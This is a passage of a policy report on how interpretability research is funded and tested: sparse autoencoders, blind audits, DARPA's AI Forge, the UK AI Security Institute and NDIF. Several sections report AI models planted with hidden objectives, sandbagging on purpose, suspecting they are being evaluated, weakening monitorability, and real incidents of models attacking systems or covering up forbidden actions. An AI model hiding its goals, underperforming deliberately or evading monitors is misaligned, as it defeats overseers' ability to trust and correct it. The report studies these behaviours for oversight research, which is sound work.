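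Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made scaling up sparse autoencoders one of its two main goals, but after these and other negative results it made basic research on them a lower priority. Smith and colleagues did find the features useful for checking data. One feature separated harmful from harmless requests by detecting question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in their own data this way, but an ordinary probe could find them too.

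Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that probing was the wrong test. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not improve a probe, because a good classifier need not depend on only a few concepts. He preferred to test autoencoders on tasks in which a person reads the features and decides which ones a model should ignore. In earlier work he had used this approach to remove gender bias from a classifier that guessed people's occupations, without using any examples labelled by gender. A member of DeepMind's team replied that the decision did not rest on probing alone, and that good uses should not be so hard to find if the method were a major advance.

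Both points have merit. The probing studies are strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders as classifiers, but much weaker evidence about using them to discover something unexpected. Marks acknowledged, however, that simply deleting gendered words had since worked well on his occupation task, so a test of discovery needs a baseline as much as a test of classification does.

### Blind audits

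In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test closer to the blind-test milestone. They trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting quirks in the software that scores a model's answers during training. One supposed quirk was that the software gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it did not belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three discovered the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke the model into revealing its objective.

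This is much better evidence of usefulness than a reconstruction score, because the teams had to find something they had not been told to look for. But it does not isolate the contribution of sparse autoencoders. The unsuccessful team could only chat with the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning, without looking inside the model, was a good baseline for the exercise. To measure the autoencoder's contribution, the organisers would have needed teams that had everything except the autoencoder.

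*AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and uses AI agents as the investigators. This makes it practical to repeat an audit with different tools. The most effective tools overall organised conversations with the model without looking at its internals. Tools that read the internals, including sparse autoencoders, helped with some models.

The agents could also fail even when a tool had found the right evidence. The raw output of the internal tools was so long and noisy that the researchers had to add several stages of filtering before an agent could use it. A program that funded only better autoencoders would have left this work undone. Results for behaviours planted with one type of training also often did not hold for those planted with another, a weakness that TrojAI's detectors shared.

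### From full explanation to monitoring

Sparse autoencoders also led to attempts to trace a model's reasoning. In March 2025 Anthropic published research on "circuit tracing", which uses a related kind of network to imitate the steps between a model's layers and produces a graph of which features influence which others. When the researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones changed the answer to Sacramento.

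The explanation correctly predicted the effect of changing the model, which automated ratings do not test. But the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One participant in the exchange with Marks liked the work mainly as a source of hypotheses, and noted that the researchers accepted having to prune enormous graphs and sometimes adjust the results by hand.

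Audits of released models are stronger evidence for interpretability in general than for sparse autoencoders. The tool Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 outputs sentences instead of extracting sparse features, and the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Nanda cites succeeded with a simpler method.

Anthropic's team has since moved further from full explanation. In December 2026, Lindsey attributed this more to the behaviour of new models than to the probing results. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read only a model's words may therefore miss more. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the cause often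 depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

Researchers have struggled to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but they have found practical ways to translate its activations into text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on its products, although Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The team's other tools are also changing quickly. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version of the "Jacobian lens", a recent method for reading out the concepts a model is using partway through its reasoning.

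### Choosing between the milestones

The table shows how the main results would have fared under each milestone. None of the studies matches the blind test exactly, so the last column gives the nearest equivalent.

| Result | Reconstruction milestone | Blind-test milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Gated design, 2024 | Probably met | Not tested |
| Matryoshka design, 2024 | Met, but with a low ranking | Not tested, though better on several other measures |
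| Probes on 113 tasks, 2025 | Not relevant | Missed |
| Probes for harmful requests, 2025 | Not relevant | Missed |
| Anthropic's four-team audit, 2025 | Not relevant | Unclear, because no team lacked only the autoencoder |
| AI agents auditing 56 models, 2026 | Not relevant | Missed overall, with some help on particular models |

The manager who chose the reconstruction milestone would have paid for new designs that met the contract's requirements, and could have used them to justify renewing the program in 2025. The manager who chose the blind-test milestone would probably have ended the program or redirected it towards tools for auditors.

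That could have been too harsh, because a two-year-old method may lose to well-developed rivals and still be worth pursuing, as the Dragon speech system was in the 1970s. A manager could use reconstruction as an early check, with a random network for comparison, and make only later funding depend on the blind test. The test and evaluation team should also build the baseline itself, because few performers would improve competing methods if their funding depended on beating them. Kantamneni and colleagues did improve the competing methods, which more than halved their autoencoders' success rate.

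Another advantage of the blind test is that it does not commit the program to one method. If most neurons already have one main function, as Cammarata argues, the case for sparse autoencoders is weaker because there is much less to untangle. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), reports that ordinary neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. It is unknown whether this holds for the frontier labs' unpublished designs. Under the reconstruction milestone, a team that discovered that neurons were already interpretable would have had no reason to pursue the finding, since it would have had nothing to reconstruct. If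 the blind-test milestone had been open to any interpretability method, the team could have entered its neurons in the competition.

A private funder is now trying something similar. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a competition between red teams and blue teams to detect deceptive reasoning or communication by language models, such as flattering users or knowingly giving them harmful advice. The blue teams do not know which deceptive behaviour they are looking for, so they cannot fit a tool to a known answer. The program supports researchers at universities and non-profits, who would otherwise have few opportunities to test their methods this way.

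The published description does not mention a comparison group using simpler tools. Without one, a blue team might win by asking the model clever questions, and the organisers could credit its interpretability method. The *AuditBench* results make this a realistic concern. The organisers could address it by giving a second set of blue teams the same models and time, but no access to the models' internals. Schmidt Sciences expects the competition to produce research papers but has not posted any results on its program page.

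## The UK AI Security Institute and the National Deep Inference Fabric: people and access to models

An interpretability program needs skilled researchers and access to the internals of large models, both of which are scarce outside the frontier labs. Two public bodies try to supply them without the usual program manager. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) hires researchers into government and tests models that companies have not yet released. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs large models on shared computers and lets researchers elsewhere experiment on the models' internals.

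### How AISI hires and what it pays

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, according to *Chief Research Officer*, its job advertisement for one of its two leaders. Unlike DARPA, AISI does much of its research itself.

The British civil service normally fills jobs through open competition, which is too slow for the people AISI wanted to hire. They were used to going from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission regulates civil service hiring and can exempt some posts from open competition. In 2024 it began testing "class approvals" with AISI. These let AISI hire several people for a defined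 type of role without asking permission for each one, provided that it gives them technical and behavioural interviews and reports the appointments. The commission later extended the method to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people whom AISI appointed to senior roles over about six months, from software engineers to the head of alignment. All 15 approvals were for 24 months, while ARPA-E gives its program directors three years. Short terms let AISI change its mix of skills as the technology changes, but a researcher may start looking for the next job halfway through a project.

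The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a call for people to investigate misbehaving AI agents, lists salaries of £65,000 to £145,000. Each salary combines base pay with a "technical allowance", which at the top level is £70,395, nearly half the total. AISI also pays 28.97 per cent of base pay into a pension but contributes nothing on the allowance, so its contribution is about 15 per cent of a £145,000 salary.

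Frontier labs pay far more than AISI, whose maximum pay is worth roughly $190,000 a year. In 2025 Anthropic advertised interpretability research posts in San Francisco at $315,000 to $560,000. AISI can instead offer influence on government, early access to several companies' models and freedom from product deadlines. It also considers applicants of any nationality, while DARPA's program managers must be US citizens.

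The US government has similar limits. Its main pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, though DARPA can hire technical experts outside the ordinary process and pay some of them more. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profit organisations, but not from companies, and the borrowed staff can keep their existing salaries. An agency can therefore borrow a professor to run an interpretability program much more easily than it can borrow someone from a frontier lab.

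### Researchers who move between labs, universities and government

Most new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada go to companies. Stanford University's *AI Index* reports that 41 per cent went to industry and 42 per cent to universities in 2011. By 2022, 71 per cent went to industry and 20 per cent to universities. Less than 1 per cent went to government in 2021. Companies have also recruited established academics. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in a 2023 article in *Science* that companies' hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold since 2006.

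These figures support the complaint that labs draw people away from public research. Universities train the specialists, often with public money, and then lose the people who would have run laboratories, taught the next students or led a government program. They leave partly for pay, but also because a lab can offer its newest models and the computers to study them. The loss may be especially harmful in interpretability, which needs outsiders to check the labs' claims. Subhash Kantamneni, for example, was the first author of the 2025 study, done largely at MIT, that found little advantage in sparse autoencoder probes. A year later he was a lead author of the tool that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6.

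His career also illustrates the opposing argument, because he took what he had learned from months of looking for strong baselines to a company that could use it on a frontier model. Lab staff who enter government bring methods with them too. Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining AISI, where he became chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination between labs and governments was important and had too few people working on it. Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, became AISI's chief technology officer. In September 2026 the government made her the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

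People also leave government. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving calls the institute his favourite job so far, but says he is returning to California for family reasons and will start a non-profit alignment organisation. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the equivalent American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025.

The statistics on PhDs count only a person's first job, so they miss anyone who later returns to public work. They also don't show whether a researcher who joined a lab could have done the same work elsewhere. The loss of researchers to labs is well documented, while the evidence that lab alumni improve public research comes mainly from individual careers. But AISI could hardly have hired its technical staff so quickly without lab alumni. A public program would gain most from hiring people who have already worked in a lab and are willing to stay for two or three years.

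Moving between AI labs and government creates conflicts of interest, since an official may be testing the models of a past or future employer. British rules can require officials to get approval for outside jobs for up to two years after they leave. In the United States, federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their finances. This is a problem for people who join from labs, where employees receive much of their pay in shares. A program manager who kept shares in Anthropic could not negotiate with the company for access to its models, and such negotiation might be one of the most important parts of the job.

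Such rules do not remove every doubt. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, under conditions that barred him from lobbying the government. He said he would give the money to charity. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes him arguing that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". His advice may be sound, but the public has to consider his paid work for two AI companies when judging it.

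### Access that others can withdraw

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had conducted research on more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. This research depends on AI companies' cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power.

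In September 2026 that cooperation failed because the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported the end of the restriction on 12 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

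A 17-day gap could take up most of the time a tester gets with a model before its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) had already reported in July that some testers were getting far less time than before. But AISI's relations with the labs did not break down. In September, a government spokesperson told City AM that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

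"Access" can also mean permission to send a model questions, read its written reasoning, record its activations or retrain it. Questions and written reasoning are enough for many safety tests. Interpretability research usually requires recording activations, and testing whether a feature causes a behaviour also requires changing them. An agreement to test a model before release does not necessarily allow either. To safely set a milestone that depends on a closed model's internals, a program manager would need a separate agreement covering them.

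### Two findings about oversight

AISI's research on monitoring shows what a government team can learn from early access. A monitor is software, often another language model, that reviews an AI agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, to stop harmful actions. AISI calls an agent "monitorable" to the extent that a monitor can catch it misbehaving.

In July 2025 AISI staff joined researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations in writing *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which described a model's written reasoning as an opportunity to detect its intention to misbehave. AISI's May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examined how long such opportunities might last. It drew on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, and concluded that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without intervention.

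The institute tested this forecast on models that companies gave it before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, the AI Security Institute's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act in real use.

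The forecast came before the tests, which makes the result more convincing than an explanation invented afterwards. But largely the same team made the forecast and chose what to measure, so an outside check would help. The finding also measures risk without explaining what has changed inside the models. It strengthens the case for monitors that read activations, like those Anthropic now runs.

Another AISI study, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (December 2025), suggests that such monitors will be hard to build. It tested ten ways to detect "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities. A second team could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging, even with methods that used the models' internals as well as methods that only questioned them.

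Retraining was more useful, and training on a single correct demonstration of a task consistently returned the sandbagging models to full performance. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An engineer could still use the method to recover a model's abilities without knowing whether it had hidden them. Like Anthropic's four-team audit, this was a blind test with a known answer, but five models are too few to rank ten methods with confidence.

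### The Alignment Project's grants

AISI also leads the Alignment Project, a grant fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The fund began in 2025 and awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, an average of roughly £450,000 per project. According to its government listing, grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers can also get computing resources. Its partners include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and ARIA.

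OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, according to Granted AI, a website about grants. That is equal to about a fifth of the total awarded in the first round. Company money lets the fund support more projects, but labs then help pay for research that may criticise them. The Alignment Project can reduce this problem by keeping its funders out of decisions about particular awards.

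Interpretability is one of many funded subjects. Granted AI lists it with scalable oversight, adversarial robustness and ways to verify behaviour, but does not give its share of the money. Some of the other awards address closely related problems. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) received two years' funding for five full-time researchers to study how models detect that they are being tested. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, Canada, reported awards for two projects on trustworthy AI, funded through the Canadian partner.

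The fund works more like a conventional grant agency than an ARPA program, which suits interpretability while researchers in the field disagree about the basic questions. But it is harder to judge than an ARPA program, because its 60 projects have different aims and no common test. The first awards date from early 2026 and many will run for two years, so it is too soon to look for results.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather AISI did not become a research funder. They consider its technical staff its most important asset and worry about spreading them too thinly. Their concern is reasonable, since working on grants takes time away from testing models. But AISI's researchers know which questions their tests cannot yet answer, and a grant can fund work on those questions by people who would never move to London or take a civil service job.

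### An experiment on a model in another building

A university researcher with a good idea for studying a large model may not have a computer that can run it. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights are public, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A widely used AI processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill more than ten processors, and a standard server has eight. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour per processor, two servers would cost $48 an hour, including the time they sit idle while the researcher reads results.

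The National Deep Inference Fabric shares this cost. The National Science Foundation announced $9 million for it in 2024, which is about the lowest estimate of what DARPA's XAI teams cost for one year. David Bau of Northeastern University, who co-invented network dissection, leads the project. *NNsight and NDIF*, by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, describes its design. The paper also surveys the research literature and finds a growing gap between the largest models and the ones whose internals researchers study.

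Suppose a researcher wants to find where Llama stores the location of a landmark. She could use a method called activation patching:

1. On her own laptop, she writes a short program with NNsight, a free software library. It contains two sentences to complete, "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".
2. She specifies a point in the model, such as the output of layer 20 at the last word of the landmark's name. Her program will copy the activations at that point from the first sentence into the second.
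3. NNsight turns these instructions into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF, where the model is already loaded.
4. NDIF's computers run both sentences, making the requested change at layer 20 while the model is working on the second.
5. They send back only the values she asked to save, such as the probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris".

If the change makes the model answer "Rome", the activations at that point carried information about the location. If the answer stays the same, she can try another layer. The weights never leave the server, and several researchers can take turns using the same loaded model. A commercial chatbot service would let her send the sentences but not change the activations.

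NDIF offers open models ranging from ones that fit on a single processor to the 405-billion-weight Llama. This range matters because an explanation that works on a small model may fail on a large one, as TrojAI's weight analysis often did. The researcher could use the same program to repeat her experiment on models of several sizes and report where it stopped working. Other groups could rerun the experiment without first finding a suitable computer.

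A shared service lets more people run an experiment, including those who want to disprove somebody else's result. Someone still has to set the research question and check whether an explanation is correct, so for a funder the service is a useful addition to a managed program but a poor substitute for one.

### Outside researchers and closed models

NDIF can serve only models whose developers have published the weights, which excludes the most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. However, the AI Security Institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Much interpretability research can therefore use open models without studying outdated technology.

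However, models with similar scores may have different internals. A lab may use an unpublished design or training method, and the behaviour that most worries an auditor may appear first in the lab's newest model. An explanation of a Llama model is at best a hypothesis about Claude or GPT, and testing it requires access to those models.

A lab could in principle run a service like NDIF on its own computers, since the design keeps the weights with the host. One reason to refuse is that users could work out some of the weights from what the service returns. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using only what the company's public API returned. A service that returned activations from every layer would reveal much more, so a lab would have to limit what each user could save. Labs also worry about exposing trade secrets and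 customers' data.

The alternative is to bring researchers to the model. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as its embedded assessors. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

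Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that an evaluator with such access test specific claims about a lab's monitors, including that they cover every place where the lab uses its models internally and that they would detect an agent acting without permission. An outsider with access only to the released product could not test either claim.

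These arrangements provide more access than any public program has obtained for ordinary researchers, but the companies chose the four organisations involved, set the terms, and can decline to renew the agreements. A doctoral student who doubts Anthropic's explanation of its own model still has no way to apply for access. A government program could negotiate places for such researchers and select them itself, allowing the company to object only on security grounds.

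## AI Forge: the US program for interpretability launched in 2026

AI Forge pays American universities to work on interpretability and related security problems, and aims to bring them into closer contact with frontier labs. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it on 1 June 2026. It keeps some features of the ARPA model, such as government-defined problems and short deadlines, but a council, not a program manager, selects the projects. By October 2026 the program had published two lists of research problems. Its public pages listed no funded projects at the time of writing.

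### From the AI Action Plan to the launch

In July 2025, Senator Brian Schatz and the White House separately proposed that DARPA lead research on interpretability. Schatz's amendment to the annual defence bill, printed in the Congressional Record as *SA 2900* (2025), would have given DARPA 90 days to begin work on analysing models' internals and detecting hidden behaviour, and a year to report its findings to Congress. The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, which meant senators could call it up later, but no vote was scheduled.

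The White House's AI Action Plan devoted a section to interpretability, control (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and adversarial robustness (keeping them working under deliberate attack). It recommended that DARPA lead a program on all three with NSF and the federal AI standards center. Unlike Schatz's amendment, this recommendation contains no deadline or reporting requirement. The section also called for a hackathon and for giving these subjects priority in the government's strategic plan for AI research. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the program's first report on its research challenges, quotes the recommendation in a footnote.

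At the launch, the standards center was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives its new name. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that President Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and that some have not done so. The center tests commercial models under voluntary agreements with their developers, so it already has the kind of contact with labs that AI Forge needs.

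DARPA chose the research problems after a workshop in January 2026. Eight frontier AI companies attended, along with chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. DARPA's description of the workshop mentions no university researchers, although universities were to do the research. Program managers usually look for ideas in laboratories, but AI Forge started with its customers and suppliers. This makes it more likely that somebody wants the results, but less likely that the problems reflect what researchers think they can solve.

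DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), names Matthew Marge as program manager. He argues that some research needs both the labs' computing power and the universities' longer-term approach. He made a similar appeal directly to researchers in a letter, *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report* (Marge, 2026). The people who shared the letter on the forum LessWrong endorsed the program as a way to get alignment research into government and military systems.

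### Five challenges and how to score them

DARPA's first report calls its goal "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that people in a particular job can use to anticipate failures and make decisions. The report sets five interpretability challenges, and a test and evaluation team could score a project on any of them if the problem had a right answer, a baseline to beat and a measurable end point.

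The first challenge is to scale up causal interpretability. Many methods show only that a feature was associated with a decision, but DARPA wants to know which internal mechanism caused the decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress. Testers can check an answer by switching the mechanism off and running the model again. Suppose this changes the model's label on 300 of 1,000 new images, and a team has to predict which ones. Always predicting "no change" would be right 70 per cent of the time, so reaching a 70 per cent milestone would not show that the team understood the mechanism. A stronger baseline would be software that makes the predictions without using the model's internals. DARPA wants operators to be able to predict behaviour "accurately", but does not set a figure.

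Some AI systems fail only after a long series of actions, and the second challenge is to find the cause without seeing inside the model. Testers could deliberately cause a failure, for example by inserting a false instruction at step 40 of a 400-step task, and have each team's tool locate the step responsible. A random guess would land within ten steps of the right one about 5 per cent of the time, but the tools would need to beat a general-purpose language model that reads the whole log. Testers could also rerun the task many times without the instruction. If the failure rate fell from 80 per cent to 10 per cent, they could be confident that the instruction was the main cause. DARPA also wants to explain failures that come from gradual drift, which may not be traceable to a single step.

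The third challenge, automated interpretability, is harder to define. DARPA wants systems that explain models working with text, images, audio and other sensor data, and that adapt each explanation to the user's job. It recognises that these systems may produce fluent but unfaithful explanations, and asks for continuous verification. This is an advance on DARPA's XAI program, which gave faithfulness much less attention. An explanation can be scored by whether it predicts what the model will do, but an analyst and an engineer may need different explanations of the same decision, so there is no single right answer. Each new general-purpose model is also likely to write better explanations, which would raise the baseline for comparison. The challenge has no end point, because its stated aim is systems that "improve as models and missions evolve".

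The fourth challenge concerns agents, AI systems that plan, use tools and update their own memory. An investigator would want to know why an agent took a sequence of actions. DARPA suggests, among other things, a behavioural "fingerprint" that links an odd action to a particular training process. Testers could check this easily by training several agents in different ways and asking a team to match each agent to its training. They could also give an agent a hidden goal, as Anthropic did with a language model in 2025. The baseline would be an investigator who reads the agent's log and questions the agent, an approach that worked better than most internal tools in *AuditBench*. For goals that nobody planted, testers have no known answer to check against, and a team could not demonstrate that operators "fully" understand an agent's decisions, as DARPA hopes they will.

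The last challenge is how to evaluate AI systems that make scientific discoveries beyond human expertise. Software can verify a formal proof and another laboratory can repeat an experiment, but a new hypothesis may remain in dispute for years. DARPA sensibly asks for ways to test the evaluators themselves. Testers could add known errors to AI-written papers and count how many an evaluator catches. But this challenge is mostly about whether a result is true, and a person could confirm every line of an AI's proof without learning anything about how the AI found it.

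All five challenges could therefore support some scored tests, and the first two are the easiest to score. DARPA says the program must measure its methods with rigorous benchmarks relevant to military and intelligence work, but the report specifies none. Individual contracts may include numerical milestones that outsiders cannot see.

### How a university gets an award

Riverside Research, a non-profit, administers the forum through which universities apply, and the company GovSignals runs its website. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes the procedure. Riverside Research sends the forum's members a call for proposals and passes their submissions to a Governing Council. The Council invites some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and selects the winners. Riverside Research then negotiates a subcontract with each winner's university. Each project lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration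 to the Council.

Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, a five-page abstract that addresses a single challenge. If it sends several, the forum evaluates only the first that meets the requirements. This limit keeps the number of proposals manageable and gives small universities the same chance to apply as large ones, but it puts universities with several strong groups at a disadvantage. Northeastern University, where the National Deep Inference Fabric is based, would have to choose between a proposal on interpretability and one on any of the other areas. A university's administration may also choose a senior professor's proposal over a better idea from a younger researcher, which the Council would then never see.

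The lead investigator and co-investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents, and the lead must spend at least 20 per cent of their working time on the project. Other foreign researchers can take part, even as technical leads, but every foreign participant must submit identity documents and a justification, and get approval before the pitch phase. These rules are looser than DARPA's rule for its own program managers, but they could still slow a field that relies heavily on international students.

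Only universities and military academies can lead projects. They may bring in companies with Riverside Research's approval, so an interpretability company such as Goodfire could join a team. National laboratories and federally funded research centers cannot join. This rules out Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which tested interpretability tools for TrojAI, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a testing partner for MICrONS. DARPA could still hire either of them as an independent evaluator, though the published procedure does not mention having one.

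Teams have to release what they produce under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and adapt it. This is one of the program's better features because a frontier lab or a doctoral student could try a method without negotiating a licence, and other researchers could rerun a project's tests on a newer model.

The program also pays for computing. Applicants estimate the cloud services or model credits they need, and these costs do not count towards the main budget. Credits for a commercial chatbot service would be enough for the second challenge, which does not use a model's internals. The first challenge requires access to activations, which these credits normally would not provide, so a team working on causal mechanisms would need to rent processors and run an open model, or get special access from a lab.

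### What $1.5 million buys

In *AI Forge Program* (2026), its first inquiry into universities' capabilities, DARPA expected projects to cost from $750,000 to "$3M or higher". The first cycle then had a cap of $1.5 million, including the university's overhead. The number of researchers this supports depends mainly on overhead and salaries.

RAISE (2025), a funding program at the University of California, Riverside (unrelated to Riverside Research), puts the cost of one graduate student at roughly $30,000 for two academic quarters. A full year would cost $60,000 if summer costs the same. The other figures in this estimate are assumptions.

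| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead | 55% of all other costs | $532,000 |
| Lead investigator | 20% of $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Travel | | $50,000 |
| Three postdoctoral researchers | $100,000 each | $300,000 |
| Nine graduate students | $60,000 each | $540,000 |
| Left over | | $28,000 |

The award would support about 12 full-time researchers and a part-time leader. If students cost $90,000 each, as they might at a university with high tuition, the team would shrink to nine. Either is a respectable size for an academic group. The same staff budget would pay for fewer than three people at the lowest salary Anthropic advertised for interpretability researchers in 2025.

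The annual funding is also comparable to what DARPA expected to pay each XAI team, but XAI lasted four years. A university can rarely recruit 12 researchers in a few weeks, so an AI Forge team must consist mostly of people who already work there. If hiring and preparing for the final demonstration take four months, the team has eight months left for research.

### The second set of challenges

DARPA promised to update the challenges every six months, and the second set appeared sooner than that. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges in four areas:

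| Area | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| Control | 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 |
| Assurance | None | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

The two remaining interpretability challenges are to predict emerging failures early enough to act, and to establish what caused them so that they can be corrected. These goals are narrower than "operational interpretability" and closer to being measurable. Testers could score a team on how many failures it predicted, how far in advance, and how many false alarms it raised.

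Interpretability's share of the challenges fell from a third to just over a fifth, but the cut is smaller than it appears from those figures. Adversarial robustness's share fell by the same amount, and the challenge on scientific discovery reappears under assurance, where it fits better. Some work on models' internals also belongs in other areas. The first set's robustness challenges included hidden backdoors, the subject of TrojAI, and one suggested approach to a control challenge was to steer an agent by changing its activations while it runs.

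Judging by the new titles, automated interpretability has no obvious successor. Dropping it would be defensible, since frontier labs are likely to develop it anyway. But DARPA's first report paired automation with checks on whether the explanations were faithful, and labs have less reason to provide those checks.

DARPA has not explained the cut in its public summary. It had asked every university to rank the original three areas by interest, which would show whether researchers wanted to work on interpretability. On its program page, DARPA reports nearly 130 responses but not the rankings.

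In August 2026 the forum's site listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The first cycle has closed, according to GovSignals, and the forum promised the next schedule for 23 October. Riverside Research may have signed contracts without announcing them. A project that started in August would not be due to finish until August 2027, so it is too early to judge the quality of the research by its lack of results.

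### Which labs take part

DARPA has not named the eight companies that attended the workshop. The forum's site lists 13 government sponsors, including IARPA, and well over a hundred universities, but no AI companies. In its June request for information, DARPA said company representatives would see the universities' responses "upon their future participation in the forum", so the companies had apparently not joined by then.

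The AI labs' participation is central to the plan. NSF describes the forum as a way to combine academic talent with the labs' computing power, models and expertise. On its program page, DARPA offers companies credibility in national security, influence over how the government will verify AI systems, and help from leading university researchers. These are plausible reasons for a lab to attend meetings and comment on proposals, but it is less clear that they would persuade it to let a professor record activations from its newest model.

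Anthropic's position is especially uncertain. The Pentagon, DARPA's parent department, has designated the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, and in October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the ruling still stood in mid-November, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

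The forum's published answers to applicants do not cover whether a team may use Claude or work with Anthropic's staff. The designation could plausibly rule out both, or make universities too cautious to ask. NSF and the standards center are outside the Pentagon and might be able to stay in contact with the company, but DARPA, which leads the program, is part of the Pentagon.

Excluding Anthropic would deprive AI Forge of one of the most active interpretability teams. Universities could still use Anthropic's published methods on open models, but they would find it much harder to study behaviour specific to Claude, such as Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. AI Forge's research might one day help with disputes like this one. The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk,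 and one of AI Forge's first control challenges is to produce verifiable records of what is running in an AI system and what has changed since the last version.

### One-year projects and a council

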